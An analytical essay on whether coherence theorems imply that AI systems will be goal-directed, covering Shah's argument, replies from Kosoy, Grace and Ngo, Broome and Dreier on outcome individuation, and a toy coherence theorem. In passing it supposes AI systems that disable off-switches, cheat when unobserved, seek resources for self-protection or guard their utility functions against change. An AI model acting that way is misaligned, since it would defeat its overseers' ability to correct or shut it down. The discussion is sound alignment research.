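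Shah noted that others had used the construction before, and he later found most of the argument in an older paper by the philosopher James Dreier. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) used it for a more hopeful purpose. They proposed training AI systems on a reward function learned from people's feedback, and wanted to show that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of histories in which the system behaves as its user intends, and so doesn't disable its off-switch or cheat when nobody is watching. If H contains any histories, then one suitable reward function rewards the system every few steps if and only if its history so far is in H. As Leike and colleagues acknowledge, this leaves open whether a model could represent such a function or learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

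A co-author of that paper commented on Shah's essay that the two constructions aren't quite the same. Under Shah's version, an agent can sometimes gain by departing from the policy and returning to it later. Imagine a robot whose policy is to switch itself off at the first step, but which would twitch at each of the next nine steps if it were somehow still running. Switching off earns one point and ends the process. Staying on earns nothing at the first step and then nine points for twitching, so a robot that maximised U would stay on, contrary to the policy. Giving the agent no points at any step after it departs from the policy fixes this, because staying on is then worth 0 and switching off is worth 1. Shah replied that he had been assuming a process that never ends, in which case either version works.

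### The twitching robot

So the first claim, that some utility function over some set of outcomes fits the agent, excludes no behaviour when the outcomes are histories. Shah illustrates this with a robot that twitches at random and an agent that always picks the option labelled "A". Neither seems to be trying to achieve anything, and it's hard to say what exploiting either of them would mean.

The random robot is harder to describe as an expected utility maximiser, because such an agent never has a positive reason to randomise. The expected utility of a coin flip between two actions is an average of their utilities, so it can't be higher than that of the better action. We can still describe the robot as a maximiser in two ways, though neither helps us predict its next movement. We can count the random numbers as part of its history, so that its policy is no longer random, or we can give every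 history the same utility, so that whatever the robot does is optimal.

A commenter worried that even a twitching robot could be a threat, since a broken robot can't twitch and it might gather resources to protect itself. Shah agreed that this would be true of a very capable machine that was trying to twitch as much as possible. The robot made of motors and a random number generator could look identical to that machine today, but it isn't trying to do that. If it breaks down tomorrow, the utility function we made from its policy gives a point for breaking down tomorrow.

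None of this shows that advanced AI will be safe. Shah separates the claim that we can infer goals from intelligence alone from the claim that people are likely to build AI systems with goals, and his essay argues only against the first. He agrees that nobody would build a highly intelligent machine that twitches, but that is a fact about people that no theorem about preferences implies. He also expects a system that explicitly represents and maximises a utility function to behave as though it has goals most of the time, because a function that a system can represent explicitly has to be fairly simple.

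An agent can still have goals even though any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. A chess program maximises the function that gives it a point for each move it in fact makes, and every other program maximises a function of the same kind. But the chess program is also good at winning games, which is true of few programs and lets us predict that it will take an undefended queen.

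Shah makes a similar point about the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would be disastrous. Suppose a function gives 1 to every acceptable history and 0 to the rest, except that it mistakenly also gives 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. That function is slightly wrong, but the worst that can result from the error is a stubbed toe. The fear makes more sense for functions built from general concepts, where a mistake about what people care about would affect many histories at once. Someone who thinks that AI systems will have functions of that kind needs a reason besides coherence.

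### How much the theorem adds

Shah argues that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has content even if every policy maximises some utility function, and that this content is mostly about probabilities. He thinks of the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. With ten outcomes, there are 45 pairs to choose between. If the choices are transitive and there are no ties, a ranked list of the ten outcomes describes all 45 choices. With lotteries over those outcomes, there are infinitely many pairs, too many to list, but ten numbers are still enough to describe the choices of an agent that obeys the axioms. The theorem doesn't restrict what those numbers are.

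This led him, in a later comment, to imagine a deterministic world in which an AI system can predict the consequences of everything it does. The system never has to choose between lotteries, so the axioms about probability don't apply, and we learn little from the theorem except that the system's preferences are transitive. Completeness also remains, but as an assumption. If AI would be dangerous in an uncertain world, it would presumably be dangerous in this one too. But hardly anyone would argue from transitivity alone that a machine will take over the world. Any danger must therefore come from which outcomes the machine ranks highly.

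Transitivity constrains an agent when the same outcomes keep coming up, as they do for someone who trades fruit. It constrains very little when the outcomes are complete histories, because an observer sees the agent produce only one of them. We can always rank that history first and put the rest in any consistent order. The theorem is more informative when outcomes can recur, as coarse descriptions of world-states can, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function will be defined on such outcomes.

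### Agents that already have goals

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, reviewed the essay and accepted its central argument, but doubted that Yudkowsky ever meant to deny it. On her reading, the premise of coherence arguments is that an agent has goals, and the conclusion is that it must maximise expected utility, which makes expected utility the right mathematics for modelling it. This reading fits some earlier writing well, such as Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, which starts from systems that have goals and try to accomplish them.

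Shah does not dispute the argument on this reading. He says that the theorems describe how an agent with goals should think. He objects that many people thought Yudkowsky's writing proved that intelligent systems have goals, whether or not Yudkowsky intended that.

Kosoy also grants, as Bales does, that we learn little from this conclusion until someone restricts the utility function. She takes this as a reason to look for better assumptions, which she thinks could be a worthwhile line of research. Other defenders of coherence arguments have proposed restrictions. Wentworth wants the utility function to be over something specific, such as the resources an agent uses, and Yudkowsky argued in 2026 that training would remove preferences for running in circles. Both add an assumption of the kind Shah said was missing.

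The larger disagreement between Shah and Kosoy is about whether a very capable planner would have goals anyway. Shah offered Google Maps as a system that finds good plans for people without trying to acquire anything for itself. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works inside a model of the world that its designers provided. A generally intelligent system would have to build its own model, and any good enough model would show that resources are useful. That is plausible, but resources are useful only to an agent that is trying to bring something about. Shah's essay had already described a system that predicts the world very accurately but doesn't use its predictions to choose its actions. Such a system could know what power is useful for and still not seek it. Kosoy's stronger, practical argument is that a system able to protect people from dangerous AI would need to make long and sophisticated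 plans, and that designs which leave much of the planning to people would fall behind. If so, there will be pressure to build systems with goals, for reasons that have little to do with coherence.

### Pressure on agents with preferences

Shah's argument is about what is logically possible. But Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, points out that a fact can make some behaviour much more likely without making any behaviour impossible. She adds that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can describe it that way. Whether it is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, and if those conflict, the agent may have a reason to change them.

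Grace's example is Assistant-Bot, a program that manages its owner's spending. It buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership that is no better than the $5 one, because its owner can't attend the morning classes. An observer could say that Assistant-Bot wanted exactly this sequence, or that it likes talking to the gym's sales program. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs these differently in different comparisons, then it is wasting money by its own standards. If it can notice this and alter itself, it will probably stop. Grace compares two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit and talk, while the couple in the other are arguing over whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is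 moving, but we would expect the second to drive off once the argument is over.

Grace then guesses that an agent that removes an inconsistency will be much the same as before, but less wasteful. Suppose an agent is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. Once the inconsistency is gone, it is much more likely to value a red ball at exactly twelve blue balls than to start wanting one particular sequence of purchases, or something unrelated to balls. An agent that wastes less is more effective at pursuing whatever it wants, so the pressure towards coherence is, on average, also a pressure towards behaviour that looks goal-directed. Grace is cautious about how strong this pressure is, because people still make the inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. An agent with nothing like preferences may not be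 under this pressure at all.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks coherence has no bearing on how AI systems will behave. It doesn't establish the second claim, that utility depends only on world-states, as one of Grace's own examples shows. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days has no inconsistency to remove. Neither does a traveller who prefers the coast road. If removing conflicts changes an agent little, an agent that started out caring about the route will probably keep caring about it.

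Ngo objected that nobody had explained what it means for a real agent to have the internal preferences that this argument relies on. Grace suggests in a footnote that something counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo thought that this again defined preferences by behaviour, so Shah's problem still applied. He compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when they reach zero. We could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they take too much damage, but a surgeon who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about how livers work. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that it would still be a great advance to prove that doctors should use something like health points to decide whom to treat first. Ngo accepted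 this for setting priorities, but not for designing organs. The parked cars give some support to Grace, since people can be in conflict about what they want while they sit still. Identifying the same thing inside a machine is harder, and her footnote doesn't settle how to do it.

Shah replied that Grace had assumed an agent that already cares about things, and about fairly simple things. He thought her argument worked under that assumption. In the discussion that followed, they separated two steps, first from being intelligent to having goals weakly, and then from having goals weakly to having them strongly. Coherence helps with the second step, though both were unsure how much. Shah's essay was about the first step, where he still thought coherence didn't help. For example, he doubted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could accurately be said to care about anything.

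### Simple descriptions of behaviour

The function we made from the robot's policy is also a poor way to describe the robot, which suggests that we could set such functions aside. Ronny Fernandez proposed this in a 2019 reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He calls a system goal-directed for you if your best way to predict it is to treat it as an expected utility maximiser. "Best" could mean quickest. You could predict a chess program's next move by working through its source code on paper, but it would be quicker to ask what you would play if you wanted to win. "Best" could also mean shortest. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts a constantly twitching robot perfectly. A program that models the entire world and searches for the action with the highest utility would be much longer and no more accurate. The choice of programming language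 changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of symbols, enough to translate one language into another.

In the comments, Shah objected that many of his relatives predict their laptops best by treating them as though they were pursuing goals, but this gives them no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. Another commenter replied that a definition of goals should also cover mice, which aren't dangerous either, and that a system is more dangerous when the description that best predicts it is of a more powerful optimiser. It is also hard to apply this test usefully to an AI system before it is built. To know whether the utility description would predict the system best, we would have to work out how it will behave, and by then we could directly answer the question we cared about, such as whether it will deceive us.

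The reward-modelling paper's co-author who had supplied the caveat also thought that complexity could rescue much of the case for goals. If a policy responds to every history in its own arbitrary way, a machine can only follow it by looking up each history in a table. Suppose that at each step the machine takes one of two actions and then makes one of two observations. The table for ten steps has (4¹⁰ − 1)/3 = 349,525 entries. For 140 steps, it has more than 10⁸³, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. So nearly all policies over long histories are impossible to build, and any real machine must treat many histories alike. The co-author thought that this brings the machine closer to caring about states.

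Shah pointed out in reply that the twitching robot is very easy to build. So is the agent that always picks option A. The simplicity requirement rules out most policies, but not the ones that made the original argument work. It also doesn't strongly favour utility functions over states. A machine needs just one bit of memory to record whether it has ever passed through Berkeley, and a utility function that rewards having done so is about as simple as one that rewards being there now.

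In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compared descriptions by calculating their probabilities. An object moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. One hypothesis is that the object is a device, which picks each move based on what is in front of it and its previous move. The other is that it is an agent, which heads for one of the balloons and usually takes a best available step. They gave the two hypotheses equal prior probability and used Bayes' rule to update on the object's path.

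An object that ran in circles for 25 steps was classified as a device, with odds of more than 200 million to one. One that went straight to the magenta balloon was classified as an agent, with odds of more than 900 to one. Another took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but was still classified as an agent because few devices would have reached it at all. An object that followed the walls was classified as a device, although an onlooker might have thought that it wanted to avoid them. For 100 random moves, neither description fitted well, and the probability of a device was 0.92.

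This gives the verdicts most people would want on the twitching robot and the circular trip. But the paper's general definition lets utility depend on the whole history, whereas the experiments allow only four goals, each to reach a particular square. The calculation therefore leaves out the possibility that the object is an agent that likes running in circles. If Orseau and colleagues had added a goal that gave a point for each step of the circle, the agent hypothesis would have fitted that path very well, and the result would have depended on the prior probability they gave that goal. They suggest giving goals with longer descriptions lower prior probabilities, and say that the answer is relative to the observer's background knowledge. A preference for running in circles has a short description, so even that prior wouldn't reliably exclude it.

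## When two outcomes count as the same

An agent whose preferences seem to run in a circle is making a mistake only if the circle ends at the same outcome it began with. More generally, a charge of inconsistency requires some option to appear at least twice. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then A appears at both ends of the chain. But if the two As are different outcomes, the agent has ranked four outcomes in order, which is consistent.

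Philosophers use the term *fine individuation* for describing outcomes in more detail, so that what looked like one outcome becomes two. James Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996) discusses the threat that fine individuation makes the axioms of decision theory trivial, because with enough detail every agent satisfies them. Dreier wanted to defend the view, which goes back to David Hume, that no preference is irrational on its own. John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes two versions of this view. Extreme Humeans claim only this, while moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational. Moderate Humeans rely on the axioms to identify those combinations, so if the axioms exclude nothing, their position is no longer distinct from the extreme one.

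### Maurice's holiday

Broome gives the example of a man called Maurice. Given a choice between Rome and staying at home, Maurice stays at home, because cities bore him. Between Rome and mountaineering he chooses Rome, because mountains frighten him. But between home and mountaineering he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, because that choice strikes him as cultured. His preferences form a cycle, yet he has a sensible reason for each of them.

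The usual response is that "home" stands for two outcomes. Here are some made-up utilities:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, when the alternative was Rome | 3 |
| Rome | 2 |
| Mountaineering | 1 |
| Home, when the alternative was mountaineering | 0 |

All three of Maurice's choices now maximise utility. But Filipović (2024) points out in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* that the same trick works for anybody. His example is Herb, who buys shares and cares only about the return. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If we split Fiat into two outcomes in the same way, Herb's preferences are as consistent as Maurice's.

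Three options, A, B and C, make three pairs, so there are 2³ = 8 possible patterns of choice without ties. Transitivity rules out two of them: choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, and the reverse. If each option is labelled with its alternative, A offered against B is a different outcome from A offered against C. There are then six outcomes, and each appears in exactly one choice. Transitivity only constrains choices that share outcomes, so it no longer rules out any of the eight patterns.

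### Dreier's remedy

Dreier answers that extra outcomes bring extra preferences. Six outcomes make 15 pairs, but Maurice could face only three of them as choices. Nobody can offer him "home, when the alternative is Rome" against mountaineering, because the alternative would then be mountaineering. Dreier calls such preferences *non-practical* and thinks that people can discover their own by imagining the case.

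Transitivity still applies to these preferences. Since Maurice prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, he has to prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. So we can ask him whether he would rather stay home than go mountaineering if staying home weren't cowardly. If he says he would still go mountaineering, he is inconsistent after all. Dreier would also ask whether Maurice cares how the two options are related. If Maurice had never noticed that his preferences form a circle, or had noticed and didn't care, Dreier would count them as irrational.

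Mamou (2018) objects with a variation on Maurice's case in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But she chooses home over Rome, because being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She would fail the test we gave Maurice, since she prefers skiing to a day at home whether or not cowardice is involved, yet her choices seem just as reasonable as his.

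This objection shows only that the test must be adapted to the agent. Mauricette splits Rome into two outcomes, so the test for her should be whether she prefers Rome without homesickness to staying at home, and she presumably does. Mamou grants that Dreier could widen the test to cover all such comparisons, but finds it implausible that people must check so many impossible choices to count as rational.

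Herb is a bigger problem for Dreier's remedy. He may well prefer Fiat-next-to-Renault to Volkswagen and have all the other preferences that transitivity requires. Filipović objects that Dreier has not explained why this should make Herb's circle any more acceptable. Every circle can be made to satisfy transitivity in the same way, because we can always invent non-practical preferences to complete it. Dreier's remedy does give the axioms some content, but only about choices that nobody can make, so an observer who sees only what an agent does will never see a violation. Broome had already concluded that even a moderate Humean has to allow any pattern of practical preferences.

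### Broome's rule

Broome's own solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a *justifier*. In another version, people may describe outcomes however they like but must be indifferent between two outcomes unless a justifier distinguishes them. Both versions count the same choices as irrational.

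If staying at home is cowardly when Maurice could go to the mountains, then the cowardice makes that day at home worse, and he may count it as a different outcome from a day at home without that option. Herb dislikes Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, but this doesn't affect the return, which is all he wants from his shares. Holding Fiat is therefore the same outcome whatever the alternative, and Herb's preferences are inconsistent.

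Most people would want these verdicts, but reaching them with this rule requires judging what is worth caring about. Broome accepts this, and uses it to argue that nobody can be a moderate Humean. Filipović shows that these judgments quickly become difficult. Suppose Maurice would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly counts as a justifier, it's hard to see why Herb's hatred doesn't. If it doesn't count, Maurice can reasonably ask why he should ignore something that matters to him.

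The economist Peter Diamond published a case in 1967 that raises the same problem for the independence axiom. Ann and Ben have equal claims to a single kidney. You think it would be equally good for either of them to have it, but you would rather toss a fair coin than simply give it to Ann. If the outcomes are "Ann gets the kidney" and "Ben gets the kidney", then their utilities are equal, and the toss is worth

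0.5 × u(Ann) + 0.5 × u(Ben) = u(Ann).

So no utility function over these two outcomes makes the toss better. But suppose giving someone the kidney is worth 1 after a fair toss and 0.8 without one. Then the toss is worth 1, giving the kidney straight to Ann is worth 0.8, and your preference for the toss fits expected utility theory.

Broome allows this redescription because giving Ann the kidney without a toss treats Ben unfairly. That is a plausible moral judgment, and it concerns how Ann got the kidney. Once she has it, who has what is the same with or without the toss. So in this case, Broome's rule requires the outcome to include some of the history.

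### Choices that depend on the menu

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen went further than Broome. He called the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused" and argued that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the agent's aims, values or norms.

In one of his examples, a guest at a dinner table takes nothing if only one apple is left in the basket, because it would be rude to take the last one. If there are two apples, she takes one. No ranking of "apple" and "nothing" fits both choices, but it would be silly to call her inconsistent.

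In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, the guest stays at home. As before, adding an option that the guest doesn't want changes the choice between the other two, but here it does so by giving the guest information about the host. Suppose tea in a house without cocaine is worth 10, staying at home is worth 5, and tea in a house with cocaine is worth 0. If the guest starts out 90% sure that the house has no cocaine, tea is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the guest accepts. After the offer of cocaine, tea is worth 0, and the guest stays at home. Ordinary expected utility theory can account for both choices without including the menu in the outcomes.

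The apple is harder to explain away, because the guest learns nothing about how it will taste from the size of the basket. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) keep a single ranking by listing, separately from the agent's preferences, the choices that a norm prohibits, such as taking an apple when it is the only one. They require only that the agent's choice be at least as good as every option the norm permits. The guest can therefore prefer an apple to nothing even when leaving the last one, because the norm prohibits taking it.

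This works, but Bossert and Suzumura's definition accepts nearly any list of prohibitions that leaves at least one option on every menu. We could therefore take any agent and prohibit everything it didn't choose on each menu. Its choices would then be the best permitted ones, even if it chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Bossert and Suzumura don't claim that every such list is a sensible norm. To use their method as a test, we need to know from some other source that people consider it rude to take the last apple, and this supports Sen's point.

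### Whether money pumps can settle it

Filipović argues that asking which agents lose money doesn't avoid this problem, because money pumps work by exchanging goods, and one person can't hand a finely described outcome to another.

Suppose Maurice has a ticket for the mountains. He pays a little to swap it for a trip to Rome, and a little more to stay at home instead. The trader then offers him the mountains again. Refusing would be cowardly, so Maurice pays a third time. He now has his original ticket and less money, even though his preferences over the four outcomes in the table are transitive. Broome calls this sharp practice. The trader's last offer makes staying at home cowardly when it wasn't before, which Broome compares to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović replies that the trader doesn't know anything that Maurice doesn't, and that consistency was supposed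 to protect people against this kind of trade.

As in Gustafsson's coffee example, Maurice is safe if he can see the last offer coming, because he would then keep Rome. But Gustafsson's improved pump also works on agents that can see ahead. In Maurice's version, he can pay a little at the start to stay at home, or he can wait. If he waits, he can either take Rome or wait again and then choose between the mountains and home. He would choose the mountains at the end, so he would take Rome in the middle, and he therefore pays at the start to stay at home.

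If "home" is a single outcome, Maurice has paid for something he could have had for nothing by waiting. But if we describe the outcomes as Maurice does, he hasn't wasted anything, because the free day at home came with cowardice and the one he paid for didn't. So the pump shows a loss only if we have already decided that the two days at home are the same outcome.

Filipović proposes describing outcomes coarsely, as goods that people can choose and exchange whatever the alternatives are. He accepts that Maurice's preferences are then both intransitive and reasonable, and concludes that transitivity isn't a universal requirement of rationality. Maurice could still avoid going in circles by taking the first holiday he finds acceptable. Mamou prefers to include everything relevant to the agent in the description, and to leave the question of which descriptions are legitimate to a separate theory.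 That theory would have to keep the axioms plausible without making them impossible to violate. These are two of the three tests that the philosopher Kogelmann sets for an account of what people choose and prefer. He argues that every existing account except his own fails at least one.

### The traveller who comes back older

Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* raises the same difficulty for predictions about AI. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are about preferences between mutually exclusive outcomes at a single moment, whereas Yudkowsky predicts how an agent will be seen to behave over time. Connecting the two requires a definition of coherent behaviour over time, and Ngo tried two definitions.

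Under his first definition, the outcomes are world-states, and one of them occurs at every step. An agent is coherent if all its choices fit some consistent set of preferences over lotteries between states, and there is a fixed utility u(s) for each state such that the agent always takes the best available action. The value of being in a state is then

V(s) = u(s) + the highest expected V(next state) that any action offers.

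This is a form of the Bellman equation, which is standard in reinforcement learning. It gives weight to every state the agent passes through, not just the last one, but a state's utility can't depend on what came before it. Under Ngo's second definition, outcomes are entire histories, and Shah's construction shows that every sequence of choices is then coherent.

Yudkowsky treats circular travel as incoherent, so he must have had something like the first definition in mind. Ngo's remark that no coherence theorem requires utility to be defined over world-states rather than histories is a problem for Yudkowsky's prediction, because the prediction depends on that definition and the theorems don't supply it.

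Ngo then argues that even the first definition excludes nothing. The traveller who makes the circular trip doesn't return to the same state, because by the end the traveller is older and has new memories, and the sun has moved. If F is the state at the start and F′ is the state at the end, the traveller can prefer F′ to F without contradiction. The same is true of any series of choices, because an agent never faces exactly the same options twice.

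Ngo notes that if we ignore an agent's memories when deciding whether two outcomes are the same, we have to call the agent incoherent for leaving a good place, looking around a worse one and coming back, even if it went there to learn something useful. Such exploration can be sensible, because memories can matter a great deal.

Including records of the past in a state also creates a problem, because a utility function over such states can capture many preferences about history. Suppose the traveller keeps a diary. A utility function over final states can then rank "San Francisco, $850, and a diary that describes the drive" above "San Francisco, $1,000, and an empty diary". This traveller satisfies the second claim, that utility depends only on world-states, and still pays for the circuit. We could distinguish this traveller from one who values the drive itself by offering to forge the diary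 for $20, but not from their behaviour on the circuit alone. The second claim therefore excludes very little unless we specify how much detail a state contains.

In everyday life, people ignore most details when they judge whether two outcomes are the same. If you refuse an ice cream and then accept the same offer a second later, Ngo would take this as evidence that your preferences are incoherent, even though accepting the second time also leaves you with the memory of having refused. We also don't treat two outcomes as different because the leaves rustled at slightly different moments. But no axiom prevents an agent from caring enormously about leaves. Ngo concludes that the first definition has content only if we sort outcomes by the features that humans consider important, and that the mathematical arguments don't apply to that definition.

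The charge of inconsistency also assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same. Ngo pointed out that no coherence theorem requires this, though he expected very capable agents to protect their utility functions from change. One commenter disagreed about the theorems, arguing that an agent that can predict how its preferences will change could bargain with its future self, and that both would do better by settling on a single utility function. Ngo said that he hadn't considered this and would have to think about it.

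Ngo later found two more gaps in the first definition. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without being incoherent. If we don't know what an agent believes, we can nearly always find strange initial beliefs that would justify what it did. We could exclude total indifference and unreasonable beliefs, but somebody would have to decide what counts as unreasonable. Ngo eventually added a note saying that he was no longer confident that either definition was useful, although he stood by the broad argument. Whichever definition we use, his point about the returning traveller applies to any attempt to find a contradiction in observed behaviour when the outcomes are complete states.

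### Restricting outcomes to what someone could care about

One commenter on Ngo's post tried to defend Yudkowsky's prediction by changing the set of outcomes. Training, evolution and other optimisation processes remove behaviour that counts as a loss by their own criteria, so the commenter proposed that outcomes should differ only in ways that such processes might select for or against. Two histories belong to the same group, and count as one outcome, if no optimisation process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them. For example, if a robot twitches in a particular random sequence, probably no such process favours that sequence over another, so both histories belong to the same group. A utility function over the groups then cannot rank the robot's actual history above all the others, and Shah's construction fails.

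This repair is the most promising because it ties the description of outcomes to the process that is supposed to make agents coherent. Ngo replied by endorsing Shah's remark that an argument of this kind rests on facts about the people who build the agents. The commenter answered that the prediction can at least be reasonably read in a way that isn't empty. That seems right, but the reading has limits. A sufficiently capable AI system is itself an optimisation process. If it cares about one particular sequence of twitches, that sequence belongs in its own group, and the robot's behaviour is coherent again. The groups are also groups of histories. People care about fair tosses and scenic drives, so the repair has to separate histories that include them from histories that end in the same place without them.

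Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a stranger example in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, where he returns to Yudkowsky's pizza diner. He says Yudkowsky tacitly assumes that the diner cares which pizza he ends up eating. Suppose the diner doesn't care about pizza at all, but enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. Then paying to swap isn't a loss, because he is paying for entertainment.

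The commenter's repair would permit this diner's preferences, since the diner himself shows that at least one person could care about such a thing. Broome's rule might well rule them out. Broome's justifiers have to make an outcome better or worse, and it's doubtful that pleasure in tormenting a waiter makes anything better. If it doesn't, the pizza at the end is the same outcome as the pizza at the beginning, and the diner has wasted his money. But he will go on swapping pizzas whatever we conclude about him. A theory of rationality may need a rule about which preferences are reasonable, but such a rule predicts behaviour only for agents whose preferences are reasonable in that sense.

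The restrictions that don't depend on any view of what matters are fairly weak. The outcomes must exclude one another, the agent's preferences must obey the axioms across the whole set (including pairs it could never choose between), and an observer can't redescribe the outcomes after seeing what the agent did. The last restriction does have some effect. If we agree beforehand that the outcomes are types of pizza and sums of money, and that the diner prefers more money to less, his three swaps contradict that description. But the contradiction might mean that he is confused or that we chose the wrong outcomes, and we can't tell which from the mathematics.

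Filipović's requirement that outcomes be goods people can exchange is nearly formal. It rules out outcomes that mention the rejected alternative, but not outcomes that mention their history. In an example he borrows from Dreier, $100 that somebody stole is a different good from $100 that somebody received as a gift, so even a deliberately coarse description can distinguish between two routes to the same sum of money. Counting two histories as the same outcome whenever they end in the same state assumes that the route doesn't matter to the agent. It is hard to believe that rationality requires this indifference, because it would then be irrational to want a fair toss for Ann and Ben. A particular agent may in fact be indifferent to the route, but we would need evidence about that agent.

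## What coherence rules out when only the final state has value

If we assume that an agent cares only about the final state, coherence has real content, because some behavior fits no utility function except one that values every final state equally. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) identifies this behavior in a toy model.

### The toy theorem

The model is a deterministic *Markov decision process*, in which the present state and the agent's action determine the next state. The process ends at a fixed time T. The agent's policy can depend on the present state and the time, but not on how the agent reached that state. Each final state s has a value v(s), and the agent gets no reward for earlier states or actions.

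An earlier state is worth as much as the best final state that the agent can still reach from it. We can calculate these values by starting at the end and working backwards:

V(s, T) = v(s)

V(s, t) = the highest V(s′, t + 1) among all the states s′ that the agent can reach from s in one step.

A policy is optimal if, from every state and at every time, it takes the agent to a next state with the highest value available. If every final state has the same value, every policy is optimal, so Wentworth and Lorell call this case trivial. They prove that some policies are optimal only in the trivial case, namely those whose choices conflict with one another in a way that connects all the final states.

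In a simple example, an agent has one step left and can end in either of two states, A or B, whichever it starts in. A policy of always staying put is optimal only if the two states have equal value, because staying in A requires v(A) ≥ v(B) and staying in B requires v(B) ≥ v(A). By contrast, a policy of always ending in A is optimal if v(A) = 1 and v(B) = 0.

With more steps, both states are worth 1 at every time before the end, because the agent can still get to A from either of them. So an agent that shuttles back and forth all day and goes to A at the last moment does as well as one that stays in A throughout. The theorem rules out contradictory choices, but it allows detours that don't lower the value of the final state.

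### The proof

Suppose a policy is optimal for some values of the final states. Suppose also that the agent can reach both A and B from each of two states at time t − 1, and that the policy picks A from one and B from the other. The first choice requires V(A, t) ≥ V(B, t) and the second requires V(B, t) ≥ V(A, t), so A and B must have equal value.

This equality is between values partway through the process, but it implies one between final states. If the agent is in A at time t and follows the policy, it will end up in some final state X. Since the policy is optimal, X is the best the agent could have reached from A, so v(X) = V(A, t). Likewise, if the agent is in B at time t, it will end up in some final state Y with v(Y) = V(B, t). Since V(A, t) = V(B, t), it follows that v(X) = v(Y).

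Such equalities form chains, so if the policy's choices require v(X) = v(Y) and v(Y) = v(Z), all three final states have the same value. Loops of inequalities also force equality. If the choices require v(X) ≥ v(Y), v(Y) ≥ v(Z) and v(Z) ≥ v(X), the three values must be equal, even though no two choices conflict. When the chains and loops connect every final state, v must be trivial, giving them all the same value.

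For the converse, we group together final states whose values the policy's choices force to be equal. The choices may also require one group to be at least as good as another. These requirements can't form a loop, because the groups in a loop would have to be equal in value and so would already be a single group. We can therefore list the groups from worst to best and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. The policy is optimal if each final state's value is its group's number, and these values are not all equal as long as there are at least two groups.

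How the theorem applies to the circular trip depends on what we include in a state. If a state is just a city, a policy of always driving from San Francisco to San Jose, from San Jose to Berkeley and from Berkeley to San Francisco forms a loop, so the policy fits only if all three cities have equal value. If a state is a city and a sum of money, there is no loop, because the money only goes down. As before, the traveller has then made a mistake only if more money is better.

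Nobody in this model trades with the agent or tries to exploit it. Wentworth and Lorell count this as an advantage, because a common objection to coherence arguments is that people would notice a money pump and stop paying. Their theorem needs only an agent that faces choices. However, a critic in the comments on the toy theorem pointed out that it can do without money pumps because Wentworth and Lorell start from utilities on final states, so they never have to defend the step from preferences to a utility function.

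### A reward for staying put

The ban on rewards along the way is essential. Go back to the two states, with v(A) = 1 and v(B) = 0, and give the agent a reward of 2 each time it stays where it is. Its totals for the last step are:

| Present state | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| B | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Staying is now the better choice in both states. The same is true with more steps left, because an agent that moves from B to A gives up a reward of 2 for a final value of 1. The same policy that fitted only equal final values now fits unequal ones, because we have changed what we allow the agent to care about.

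We could make any policy optimal by rewarding the actions it takes by more than any possible gain in final value from acting differently. This is a slight variation on Shah's construction. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their theorem depends on excluding such rewards.

### Checking a cache of values

A few months earlier, Wentworth (2024), in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, had approached the same idea through a familiar programming technique. A program that needs the same intermediate results many times can store them in a table, called a cache, instead of recomputing them. In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it. If three consecutive entries in a cache of Fibonacci numbers are 3, 5 and 11, the cache contains an error, because 3 + 5 is 8. We can tell this without looking at the other entries. Wentworth calls a cache *coherent* if it passes all of these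 local checks.

His next example is a game. The player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it. On each turn there are four options:

- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone
- add 2
- subtract 1
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

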